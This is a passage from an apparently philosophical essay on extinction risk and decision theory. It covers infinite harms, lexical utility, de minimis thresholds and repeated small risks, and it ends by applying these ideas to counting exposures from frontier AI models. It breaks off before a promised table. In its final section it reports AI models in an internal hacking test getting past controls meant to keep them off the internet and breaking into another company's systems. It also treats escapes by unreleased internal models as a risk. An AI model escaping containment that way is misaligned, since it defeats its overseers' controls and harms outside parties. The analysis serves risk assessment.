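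A better argument for infinite harm is that humanity's expected future is infinitely long if there is any chance, even one in a million, that humanity lasts forever. It can be infinitely long even if extinction is certain to come eventually. For example, if the risk of extinction in century k is 1/(k+1), the chances of surviving through centuries 1, 2, 3, … are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, and their sum, the expected number of centuries survived, is infinite. Anyone who thinks the loss is finite has to rule out all such futures, perhaps because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, or deny that each extra century adds as much value as the last.

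That answer supports the first premise but undermines the third. If losing an endless future is infinitely bad, then improving the chance of having one is infinitely good. A telescope that spots dangerous asteroids would have infinite expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and so would a new technology with a small chance of preventing extinction. This contradicts the paper's claim that gains are "necessarily finite".

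### When every option scores minus infinity

Even if the premises were true, they would give no guidance in most real decisions. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but each can cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if a death counts as an infinite loss, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, and so does giving no drug. The standard rule permits any option unless another has a higher expected value, so it permits all four.

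If extinction counts as an infinite loss, an experiment with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone has an expected value of minus infinity, and so does a deliberate attempt to kill everyone. Sunstein objected that strong precaution forbids every option. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* gives the example of greenhouse gas emissions, where it forbids both cutting them and failing to cut them. Infinite losses have the opposite effect under the standard rule of maximizing expected value, because when all the options are equally bad, the rule permits any of them.

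The argument does select an option when exactly one carries no chance of extinction. Doing nothing isn't such an option, since an asteroid may strike whatever people do. Taleb and colleagues say that some risks are zero for practical purposes. That would help if the loss were enormous but finite. With an infinite loss, a risk drops out of the calculation only if its probability is exactly zero. They acknowledge this, writing that any uncertainty about a probability people expect to be zero brings the infinities back.

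Pascal's wager, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God, has the same flaw. If God exists, a believer gains infinite happiness, so even a small chance that God exists gives belief infinite expected value, while its worldly costs are finite. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* why this doesn't show that anyone has to believe. A person could instead toss a coin and believe only if it lands heads, or believe only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Both plans also have infinite expected value, because a millionth of infinity is still infinity. Going out for a hamburger does too, since there is some chance of becoming a believer afterwards.

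Infinities can also appear on both sides of a comparison. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, supposes that the United States abandons its climate commitments and burns as much fossil fuel as it can. This might cause a runaway catastrophe, or it might provoke voters into electing the country's first Green government. Cutting emissions might save the planet, or it might conceivably cause a depression, militarist regimes and a nuclear war. If a mere possibility is enough, however improbable, both policies have infinite expected benefits and infinite expected harms, and the difference between two infinities is undefined.

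In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben argues that a plausible chance of extinction from AI would outweigh any finite benefit. He adds that humanity might also die out for lack of AI, that the two infinite losses cancel, and that people should therefore build AI for its remaining finite benefits. But the losses don't cancel that way. Building AI and not building it both score minus infinity, and adding finite benefits doesn't change either score, so the two options tie.

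The obvious remedy is to rank a smaller chance of an infinite loss as better than a larger one. Hájek and Jackson discuss the same idea for gains, where anyone would prefer a 90% chance of infinite happiness to a 10% chance. But if we rank the options by probability, we no longer need to treat the loss as infinite.

### Putting catastrophe first

Lexical utility gives each outcome two numbers and compares the second only when the first are equal, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, describe a model of this kind by the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches. An outcome's first number is −1 if it is a catastrophe and 0 if it isn't. The second is its ordinary utility, which covers everything else people care about. For each option, one averages both numbers over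 the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The first average is minus the probability of catastrophe, so the best option is the one least likely to end in catastrophe, and ordinary utility matters only when options tie on that probability.

The model solves the doctor's problem by ranking the third drug highest. If a death is the catastrophe, the three drugs have first numbers of −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, and giving no drug has −1. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives almost the same pair of numbers from axioms about preferences, one of which describes an "infinitely bad" outcome. Its first number is the probability of safety minus one, and its second is the expected utility given safety.

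The lexical model drops an assumption of standard decision theory called continuity, which implies that a person would accept some small enough chance of extinction in exchange for an extra dollar on an otherwise ordinary day. Under the lexical model, a person would refuse any chance of extinction, however small, for the dollar. When no option can lead to catastrophe, the first numbers are all zero and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

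Now suppose a government can afford only one of two health programmes:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of causing extinction | 1,000 in a billion | 1,001 in a billion |
| Expected lives saved | 100 | 10,000,000 |
| Lexical utility | (−0.000001000, 100) | (−0.000001001, 10,000,000) |

The model selects programme A. The first numbers differ in the ninth decimal place, so the extra 9,999,900 lives don't affect the choice. The model would still select A if programme B saved a billion lives.

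Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction to within one in a billion, so in practice the choice would depend on errors in the estimates. Bartha and DesRoches reply that people needn't know the probabilities precisely, and they give examples in which knowing that a probability isn't zero is enough. That works if one option is completely safe, but it doesn't help people choose between two risky programmes whose plausible ranges of risk overlap almost entirely.

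Exact ties in extinction risk will also be very rare, because almost any large decision, such as where to build a hospital or how to tax fuel, must change that risk by a tiny amount. A government that followed the model strictly would therefore hardly ever consider health, wealth or freedom for their own sake.

*Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) extends the model to cases with several possible catastrophes, in answer to critics who say that precaution offers no way to divide resources among them. Suppose all the catastrophes count equally, and another million dollars could reduce the risk of extinction from asteroids by one in a billion or from engineered viruses by one in a million. The money should go to reducing the risk from viruses. But the same reasoning applies to the next million, so no money would go to purely ordinary goods as long as more spending could reduce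 any extinction risk.

### Stefánsson's trilemma

Most defenders of the precautionary principle don't want to be so absolute. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2019) proved impossibility results that show how hard it is to allow any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. According to the paper, a defender who allows such trade-offs apparently has to ignore small differences between catastrophic risks or set a threshold below which the principle no longer applies to those risks.

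Stefánsson has since argued that the lexical model either permits choice cycles, leads to paralysis, or gives extreme importance to even the smallest difference in value.

Choice cycles can arise if people overlook small differences in risk. Suppose they treat two extinction risks as tied when the gap between them is less than ten in ten million:

| Option | Chance of extinction | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
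| X | 10 in ten million | 1,000 |
| Y | 16 in ten million | 2,000 |
| Z | 22 in ten million | 3,000 |

Y beats X, because the risks count as tied and Y saves more lives. Z beats Y for the same reason. But the difference in risk between X and Z is twelve in ten million, which is too large to overlook, so X beats Z. Whichever option people hold, they would pay a little to exchange it for the one that beats it, and after three exchanges they would have their original option and less money.

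If every difference in the probability of catastrophe counts, the result could be paralysis, particularly if many outcomes are catastrophes. In an example of Smith's, a friend has a headache and the pharmacy is a short drive away. If a death is a catastrophe and the drive has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone, then relieving any number of headaches could not justify the drive. This is paralysis in the sense that ordinary reasons for doing anything lose their force, though there is still a recommended option under the model, which is to stay at home.

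A defender might therefore count only very large disasters as catastrophes, such as those that kill at least a billion people. A disaster that killed 999,999,999 people would then be an ordinary loss. Under the model, accepting that disaster for certain would be better than taking a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster that killed one more person.

The third difficulty is less serious when extinction is the only catastrophe. Losing the last survivors means losing everyone who might have descended from them, so the difference between a few survivors and none can be enormous. But a few hundred survivors who would die out within a century still count as avoiding catastrophe, even though their fate is hardly better than immediate extinction. Under the model, the certain death of 99% of humanity would also be preferable to an extra one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, provided the remaining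 1% would recover.

Adding more levels could soften that result. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne's version of the model lets people recognise several kinds of catastrophe and decide which may be traded against each other. For example, one person may think it is never acceptable to lock up a suspect who hasn't been convicted, while another accepts it to prevent a terrorist attack. Someone could put the death of most people on the same level as extinction, but they would then have to say how many deaths are as bad as extinction, which is the kind of exchange rate the lexical model was meant to avoid.

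A person can still hold the lexical model consistently if they never overlook a difference in risk and accept that ordinary goods will almost never matter. Few people who call for precaution seem to hold that position.

### A very large but finite loss

Ordinary expected-value reasoning treats extinction as a huge but finite loss, so the probabilities and the benefits always matter. Programme B carries an extra extinction risk of one in a billion. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today count, that risk adds about eight deaths on average, while programme B saves almost ten million more lives than programme A.

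Counting future generations makes the loss larger, by an amount that depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. One influential model, explained in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, assigns the same value to every century and multiplies it by the chance that humanity is still there. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries, which gives Thorstad's figures of four centuries and nearly a thousand. Removing all the risk from the present century, but not from later ones, adds exactly one century of expected value in both cases, because a higher risk makes the improvement larger but leaves less future to save. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses results like this to argue that pessimism about extinction can weaken the case for spending heavily to prevent it.

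His critics reply that the constant risk may be much lower than he assumes. According to the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Someone who considers 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should expect about 5,500 more years, the average of the 1,000 and 10,000 years those risks imply. With eight billion people alive at any time and lifespans of eighty years, that future contains 550 billion lives. The extra risk from programme B then means an average loss of 550 lives, and programme B is still far better.

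Programme A becomes the better choice only if extinction would prevent about 10^16 lives. That is how many people would live if the earth supported a billion people at a time, each for a hundred years, for a billion years. Someone who expects a future that large may therefore make the same choice as someone who uses the lexical model, but only the former can state what would change their mind, such as a shorter expected future or more lives saved by programme B.

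A finite loss can therefore be as demanding as an infinite one. Hájek and Jackson make this point about Pascal's wager. Pascal's audience is finite, so one of its members must assign the lowest positive probability to God's existence. A large enough finite reward would persuade even that person without violating standard decision theory.

But huge finite values can also let tiny probabilities dominate a decision. In Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, retold by Hájek and Jackson, an unarmed mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can deliver at only one in 10 quadrillion. That still makes the offer worth 100 happy days on average, and the money is worth only one to him, so he hands it over. Anyone who wanted to stop an activity could use the same trick by describing a large enough disaster. Most people feel that this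 reasoning has gone wrong, but the alternatives are also unattractive. Hájek and Jackson cite an argument that anyone who rejects the reasoning must either be implausibly averse to risk or have circular preferences.

Rendall thinks that treating a loss as finite gives sensible guidance if people attend to the evidence. He adapts an example of Weitzman's in which a homeowner gets conflicting advice about fire. One adviser puts the yearly chance of losing the house at one in 10,000, and another puts it at one in 1,000. The owner is 60% confident in the first adviser and 40% in the second, and would value the insurance payment at $500,000. A policy is then worth about $230 a year, so it makes sense to pay $200 even though the more optimistic adviser is probably right. Paying $2,000 would not make sense, whereas if losing the house were an infinite loss, no price would be too high.

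Rendall still sees a use for a near-absolute rule. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that well-grounded possibilities of disaster should take priority over equally well-grounded hopes. Rendall defends this as a practical rule for a few apocalyptic risks, such as nuclear war, because officials who recalculated the odds each time might take such gambles too lightly. He adds that for most actions, we have no more reason to expect catastrophe from acting than from abstaining. Because the rule is justified by its results, it allows an exception when every alternative is more dangerous.

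### The lowest available risk

The infinite-harm argument makes sense as guidance only if it becomes a rule for minimising the probability of extinction. That rule favours the option with the lowest risk, even if the risk is not zero, and gives no special status to doing nothing. Suppose asteroids have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction over the coming century. A deflection system would remove that risk but create a one-in-ten-million chance that somebody used it to steer an asteroid into the earth. A government following the rule would build the system, because refusing to add any risk of extinction would leave it facing ten times the danger.

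Taleb and colleagues would warn that new interventions often have unforeseen effects, so the one-in-ten-million figure may be much too low. That is a good reason to examine the estimate, and perhaps to reject the system if misuse turns out to be a greater danger than asteroids, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risks of not acting.

Under both the lexical model and the finite valuation, the government should build the system if it is cheap, but the two differ on how much it should be willing to spend. The system lowers the chance of extinction by nine in ten million, which is equivalent to saving 7,200 of the people now alive. A government that assigned a finite value to extinction would increase this figure by whatever weight it gave to future generations, then compare the result with what the same money could do elsewhere. Under the lexical model, it would give up any amount of ordinary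 goods to build the system, as long as doing so didn't raise the risk of extinction in some other way.

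## Judging one small risk alone or as part of a series

A government that builds the deflection system accepts a small risk of extinction to remove a larger one. Taleb and colleagues warn that if one such risk is reasonable, the next will be too, so anyone who accepts one must accept them all. On this view, the danger of a long series of risks rules out taking even one. The claim is true of some reasons for taking a risk, but not all.

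### Acts and policies

An act is a single decision, such as allowing one experiment. A policy is a rule that settles a series of decisions, such as allowing every experiment whose risk of ruin is at most one in ten thousand. If the experiments never end, that policy can make ruin nearly certain. But an official who allows the first experiment may instead have a policy of allowing a hundred such experiments and then stopping, which carries a total risk of just under 1%. She would refuse the next experiment, though it is as dangerous as the first, because the first hundred have used up her limit.

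Her limit is harder to keep than it looks. After a hundred safe experiments, the 1% risk is in the past, and another hundred would carry the same 1% as the first. If she restarts the count for that reason, she will have the same reason to restart it after the next hundred, so she has no limit. The policy works only if she keeps to it when breaking it looks as reasonable as starting did. Taleb and colleagues are right to worry about officials who can't keep to such a limit. A limit that renews itself also fails in the end, since at a 1% risk per century, the chance of survival halves about every 6,900 years.

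The official can also stop because the benefits shrink, a reason that doesn't depend on past risks. Suppose she counts ruin as a loss of a million units, so that a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin is an expected loss of 100 units. The first experiment is worth 1,000 units, the second 500, the third 250, the fourth 125 and the fifth 62.5. She allows the first four, which carry a total risk of 0.04%, and refuses the fifth.

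If every experiment is worth 1,000 units and nothing else changes, then accepting one does mean accepting all. She can expect about 10,000 experiments before ruin, worth ten million units in total, against a loss of one million, so by her own figures the endless series is worthwhile even though it is certain to end in ruin. Anyone who finds that absurd in the case of human extinction probably thinks a million units is far too low. But if the loss from ruin is more than ten million units, even the first experiment isn't worthwhile, because its average loss exceeds 1,000. When the risks, the benefits and the loss from ruin stay constant, judging one experiment gives the same answer as judging the whole series, and that answer depends on how bad ruin is.

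### Double or nothing

A gambler bets his whole fortune on a coin flip that he has a 51% chance of winning. If he wins, his money doubles, and if he loses, he has nothing. Each bet multiplies his expected wealth by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so he bets everything again after each win.

| Rounds | Expected wealth, starting with $1,000 | Chance of having anything left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,020 | 51% |
| 5 | $1,104 | 3.5% |
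| 10 | $1,219 | 0.12% |
| 100 | $7,245 | about 6 in 10^30 |

Ten rounds multiply his expected wealth by about 1.22, but he almost always ends with nothing. About once in 840 attempts he ends with $1,024,000, and that result accounts for all of his expected wealth.

A gambler who maximises expected wealth should always play another round. But if he never stops, he loses everything with probability 1, so his expected wealth from endless play is zero. Choosing the best option at every step leads him to the worst policy. No policy is best, because planning one more round always gives a higher expected wealth than stopping.

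This is a good objection to maximising expected money, but not to maximising expected value in general. Most people would gain less from a second million dollars than from the first. If each doubling of wealth is equally valuable to the gambler, he should stake only 2% of his fortune on each bet. He then never loses everything, and after 10,000 bets his fortune has typically grown about sevenfold. With the same coin, the gambler who started with 100 units and staked one unit at a time had only a 1.8% chance of ever going broke.

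Even the reckless strategy makes sense for people who can pool their results. If 10,000 donors each play ten rounds with $1,000 of their own, about twelve of them will win every round, and a charity will receive about $12.2 million instead of $10 million. Humanity can't pool its results, because there are no other humanities whose winnings could make up for its loss. The example also shows little about tiny risks, since each round carries a 49% chance of losing everything.

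### Risks too small to count

The official might instead set a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a risk may be ignored. If she sets it at one in a million, she can allow any experiment with a lower risk without adding that risk to a total.

People routinely act to prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks, as Lewis (2023) points out in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian", so a risk of that size is not obviously negligible. In "Correspondence", the philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) accepted that a person might reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody by accident. But he thought few people would say the same of a nuclear engineer with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The engineer's risk amounts to one expected death, while the same chance of human extinction amounts to about eight thousand, even if only people now alive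 count.

Small risks also add up, and in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that this creates a dilemma about where to apply the threshold for ignoring a risk. A chemical might have a one-in-100,000 chance of killing somebody in any given town of a thousand people. If half a million towns each ignore that risk and allow the chemical, the chance that somebody dies is over 99%. Applying the threshold town by town therefore lets people ignore an almost certain death. To apply it globally instead, a regulator must consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, as well as the other chemicals that people are likely to introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson think nobody with ordinary knowledge could do that.

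They also object to ignoring a tiny risk completely. Suppose two playground paints are identical, except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the principle treats the paints as equally good, even though the safer one is obviously better.

Regulators account for accumulation roughly, by setting stricter thresholds for risks that come from many sources. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* considers drinking water that contains hundreds of chemicals, each posing a cancer risk of no more than one in ten million a year. Because such risks can accumulate, the US Food and Drug Administration sets stringent criteria for food additives. Proposed thresholds for radiation are typically higher because it has far fewer sources. This approach resembles dividing a risk budget among the expected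 sources, so the threshold depends on a count of those sources, which the official hoped to avoid.

Another proposal is to ignore any man-made risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that some natural risks are worth avoiding, such as exposure to radon, a radioactive gas. The proposal doesn't limit the total risk either. If natural causes had a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, a thousand technologies could each add that much risk and be ignored, though together they would add about one in 870 a year.

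Adler (2007) argues in *Why De Minimis?* that fully rational policymakers would have no use for de minimis thresholds. At most, thresholds help real officials, who have limited time and knowledge, and even then it isn't clear which thresholds are justified. Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as useful in practice. They say the debate has relied too much on probability alone, and they also consider the uncertainty and knowledge behind an estimate.

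The same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. A person may give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because she has tested it thoroughly, or because she knows only that it has either two heads or two tails. An official has more reason to ignore a tiny risk if she has good evidence that it is tiny, but good evidence doesn't stop risks from accumulating. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued that their dilemma arises at every level of confidence for which someone sets a threshold. They clarified the argument in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), their reply to Aven and Seif.

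Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, argues that whether a risk is negligible depends on how abnormal it is, not how improbable. A possibility is abnormal if, given the evidence, it would need much more explanation than its absence. Suppose a driver is choosing between two shops, and the route to one passes some diplomatic buildings. He might hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and start a nuclear war. Smith would let him ignore this possibility, because such a strange chain of events would need a great deal of explanation. But someone playing Russian roulette can't ignore the bullet, however many chambers the revolver has. Some chamber has to come up, so no special explanation is needed if it's the loaded one.

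Lundgren and Stefánsson object that people could then ignore very severe dangers, such as high levels of radon in building materials. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A high radon level would not call for special explanation if someone knew only that levels are low on average, but it would if thorough tests had found nothing. He also suggests using ordinary expected utility to break ties, which gives the right answer about the playground paint.

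Abnormality is less useful for judging repeated risks because it doesn't accumulate. In Smith's theory, the possibility that at least one of several things goes wrong is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. Suppose a damaged roof rests on twenty supports and falls if any of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so any failure would be abnormal, but each still has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that the roof falls is 18%, yet in Smith's theory its fall is no less abnormal than a single support's failure. False alarms that could start a nuclear war raise the same problem. A war started by any one alarm might need a special explanation, but with enough alarms, one may well start a war.

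### Permissible one by one, forbidden together

Thresholds cause a similar problem in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in which two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches that will each kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He believes he may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill an innocent person, and he doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

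Suppose the shooter may fire only when the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%, and each of two skiers has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. He may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%, so apparently he may not shoot both. He could answer that he should judge each shot separately. But if he could hit both skiers with one bullet, that shot would carry the full 7.8% risk and be forbidden. He could then kill the same two people with two bullets but not with one, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

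In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest applying the threshold to each possible victim instead of to the total. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two. Huemer (2010) challenges this in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* with the case of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is a 10% risk for each innocent person, he has to destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%. The proposal also doesn't help with extinction, because every exposure threatens the same people, so the risk to each of them grows as fast as the total.

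Huemer also considers the official's reply that earlier acts use up a limit. He thinks it fails for large policies such as criminal justice. Suppose a country accepts a 1% risk of ever punishing an innocent person. Even if its courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 100,000, a thousand convictions just under that threshold would use up the limit. Suppose instead that each jury has a 5% limit and counts only the risks its own members have taken before. Then one jury may convict when it is 95% certain, while another that has already taken a 4% risk must be 99% certain.

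The objection is weaker against a limit on extinction. Wrongful convictions are terrible, but a country can't have courts without some, so a 1% limit on the chance of ever convicting an innocent person is absurdly strict in a way that the same limit on causing human extinction is not. Huemer's question about whose risks count is still serious, because if several governments share a limit, what one may do depends on what the others have already done.

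People do seem to accept repeated small risks of grave harm in ordinary life. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, tries to reconcile three common judgements about this:

1. Saving one life is more important than curing any number of headaches.
2. When the choice comes up only once, it is right to cure the headaches if there are enough of them and a death is unlikely enough.
3. People may keep making that choice, even though they know that somebody will eventually die.

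Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argued that putting lives before headaches is inconsistent with accepting a tiny risk of death to cure one. If a headache pill has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing the person who takes it, and thirty million people take it, the chance that at least one of them dies is 95%. Together, the individual choices come very close to sacrificing a life to cure headaches.

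Lazar thinks people can keep all three judgements if they consider both each person's prospects beforehand and what happens to people in the end. Beforehand, each patient may have good reason to take the pill. He points out that without the third judgement, many risky activities that people consider permissible would be wrong.

This permission is harder to extend to extinction. When the pill kills one patient, it still cures the headaches of millions of others, and the next risk falls on somebody else. Extinction leaves nobody to enjoy the benefits, and each exposure puts everyone at risk again. There may also be special reason to prevent harms that would affect many people at once. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that it can be right to prevent a small risk that many people suffer serious harms rather than save a few people who would certainly suffer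 the same harms.

### Satan's apple

A series of steps can end in disaster even when no single step adds any risk. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible.

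Satan asks Eve to consider one piece of the apple at a time. If she takes finitely many of the other pieces, taking the first gives her more apple and she can still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have the first piece too. Either way, she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

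If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should judge the whole plan. Arntzenius and colleagues show that with infinitely many choices, choosing the best option for each piece need not produce a good plan. Taking the first million pieces and no others is a good plan, although taking one more would be slightly better. The double-or-nothing gambler is in the same position, because every extra round raises his expected wealth but never stopping leaves him with nothing.

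If she decides about one piece after another, she needs a way to bind herself, or commit irrevocably to a plan in advance. Otherwise, after the millionth piece she will have a good reason to take the next. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice won't affect later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. In their view, she then suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence of standard decision theory. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that people like Eve could be exploited for money even though their preferences have no obvious defect, as with the choice cycles in Stefánsson's trilemma.

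The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse all further pieces, but each time has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in. She will refuse almost every piece, but over an infinite series she is certain to take infinitely many, and so she loses the Garden. A promise to stop running a risk of ruin has the same weakness if the chance of breaking it never falls.

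Arntzenius and colleagues also consider a version in which Eve has an endless line of advisers, each alone in a cubicle and responsible for one piece of the apple. Each should advise her to take that piece, but if they all do, she is expelled. Successive governments face a similar difficulty if each decides only about the risks it takes itself and none can bind the next.

Ordinary ruin differs from Eve's problem because each step adds to the danger. Every pull of the trigger in Russian roulette has a one-in-six chance of killing the player, while no single piece of apple makes Eve's expulsion more likely. An official who counts the full risk of each exposure therefore has a reason for caution at every step, which Eve lacks. Binding is most useful to an official with a fixed limit, because it stops her from restarting the count after each run of good luck.

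### The devil's trades

Each step can also seem worthwhile when it does add a little risk. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

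| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 10^50 | 95% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Refusing ten times as much life because of so small a risk seems too cautious. But someone who accepts all 50,000 trades has given up a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death.

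Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of valuing such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. Under a reckless theory, a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any certain good. Under a timid theory, at some point no gain, however large, justifies a slight increase in risk. Under a third kind of theory, gamble C can be better than B, and B better than A, without C being better than A. The person could then approve each trade without having to prefer the last ticket to the first.

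Someone who tolerates no risk of ruin avoids recklessness by refusing the first trade, but timidity doesn't require refusing it. Suppose a person values y years of life at y/(y + 100), so that a hundred years are half as good as living forever. She maximizes expected value by accepting five trades and refusing the sixth, which gives her a 99.5% chance of living another 100,000 years. The sixth trade would offer a million years, but her life is already so close to the maximum value that the extra 0.1% risk isn't worth it. Accepting the first trade doesn't commit her to the rest, because the value each trade adds eventually shrinks to almost nothing.

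The drawback is that she refuses the sixth trade however many years the devil adds to it. Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit hard to accept for goods like saving lives or the survival of civilisation, where having far more seems far better. Without a limit on value, any stopping place looks arbitrary because the next trade seems better still, but an arbitrary stopping place can be a good one. A person who decides in advance to stop after fifty trades has a 95% chance of living 10^50 years. Being unable to justify stopping at exactly fifty seems a poor reason for her to have refused the first trade.

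## Counting exposures across frontier AI releases

Nobody knows the number of exposures, n, or the hazard of each, p, for frontier AI, whereas the person who trades with the devil knows how many offers she has accepted and what each one did to her chances. The hazard also means little until someone has chosen what counts as one exposure.

### Choosing a unit

Public release is the obvious unit for counting exposures, though the danger can begin earlier. A release has a date, outsiders can see it, and it exposes a model to far more people and tasks than any test does, including people who want to use it for harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), summarised by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes three stages in a model's life. OpenAI first trains and tests the model in isolation, then lets its staff use it for real work, and finally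 offers it to the public. The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

An exposure could instead be counted each time a company gives its staff access to a new model. At that stage, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, and OpenAI calls the step a major change in risk. An earlier OpenAI post, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), supports counting this step because it reports that some staff using a model built for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access in response.

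Even a training run can count as an exposure. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Nobody died, but the break-in shows that a model can do damage outside the company before anyone decides to release it.

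OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. OpenAI therefore already uses the training run as its unit for safety documentation.

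Research can also involve larger groups of AI agents than ordinary use. OpenAI gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli says that tests of single agents can't always predict how agents will behave together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. Running one copy of a model may therefore be a different exposure from running 10,000 cooperating copies.

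Updates are harder to count because they range from a change of tone to a large gain in ability. A single model can also exist in several variants. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) separately assesses a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. And a model can become more dangerous without an update when people build better tools around it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may later be able to do.

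Counting exposures by year of operation avoids these problems because it covers everything that happens in that time, including the use of old models. It suits state risks. But reviewers decide on individual models, and they can't tell from a yearly hazard whether to approve a particular one.

Any of these units can work if the risk and the count both use the same one. If each release carries a risk of one in ten thousand, thirty releases a year carry a yearly risk of about 0.3%, and ten such years carry about 3%. But someone who mistakes the 0.3% for the risk per release and compounds it over the 300 releases in those ten years will get 59%.

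### Models that never reach the public

The choice of unit matters a great deal for Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers the company's August 2026 risk report, which describes a model that appears more powerful than Mythos 5, Anthropic's top model at the time. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but the company has no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them.

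The AI blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. Anthropic says it is less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

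A count of public releases includes Mythos 5 but leaves out Model 2, an internal model. This omission matters because an internal model can harm people outside the company. If it writes its developer's code and generates data, it can affect later models, including ones that the public will use. The hazard of a later release might include some of that danger, but a count of releases would not include an escape during internal use.

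How much a release count misses depends on how many models a developer trains for each one it releases. Suppose a developer trains ten, gives two of them to its staff and releases one. All the figures in this table are invented:

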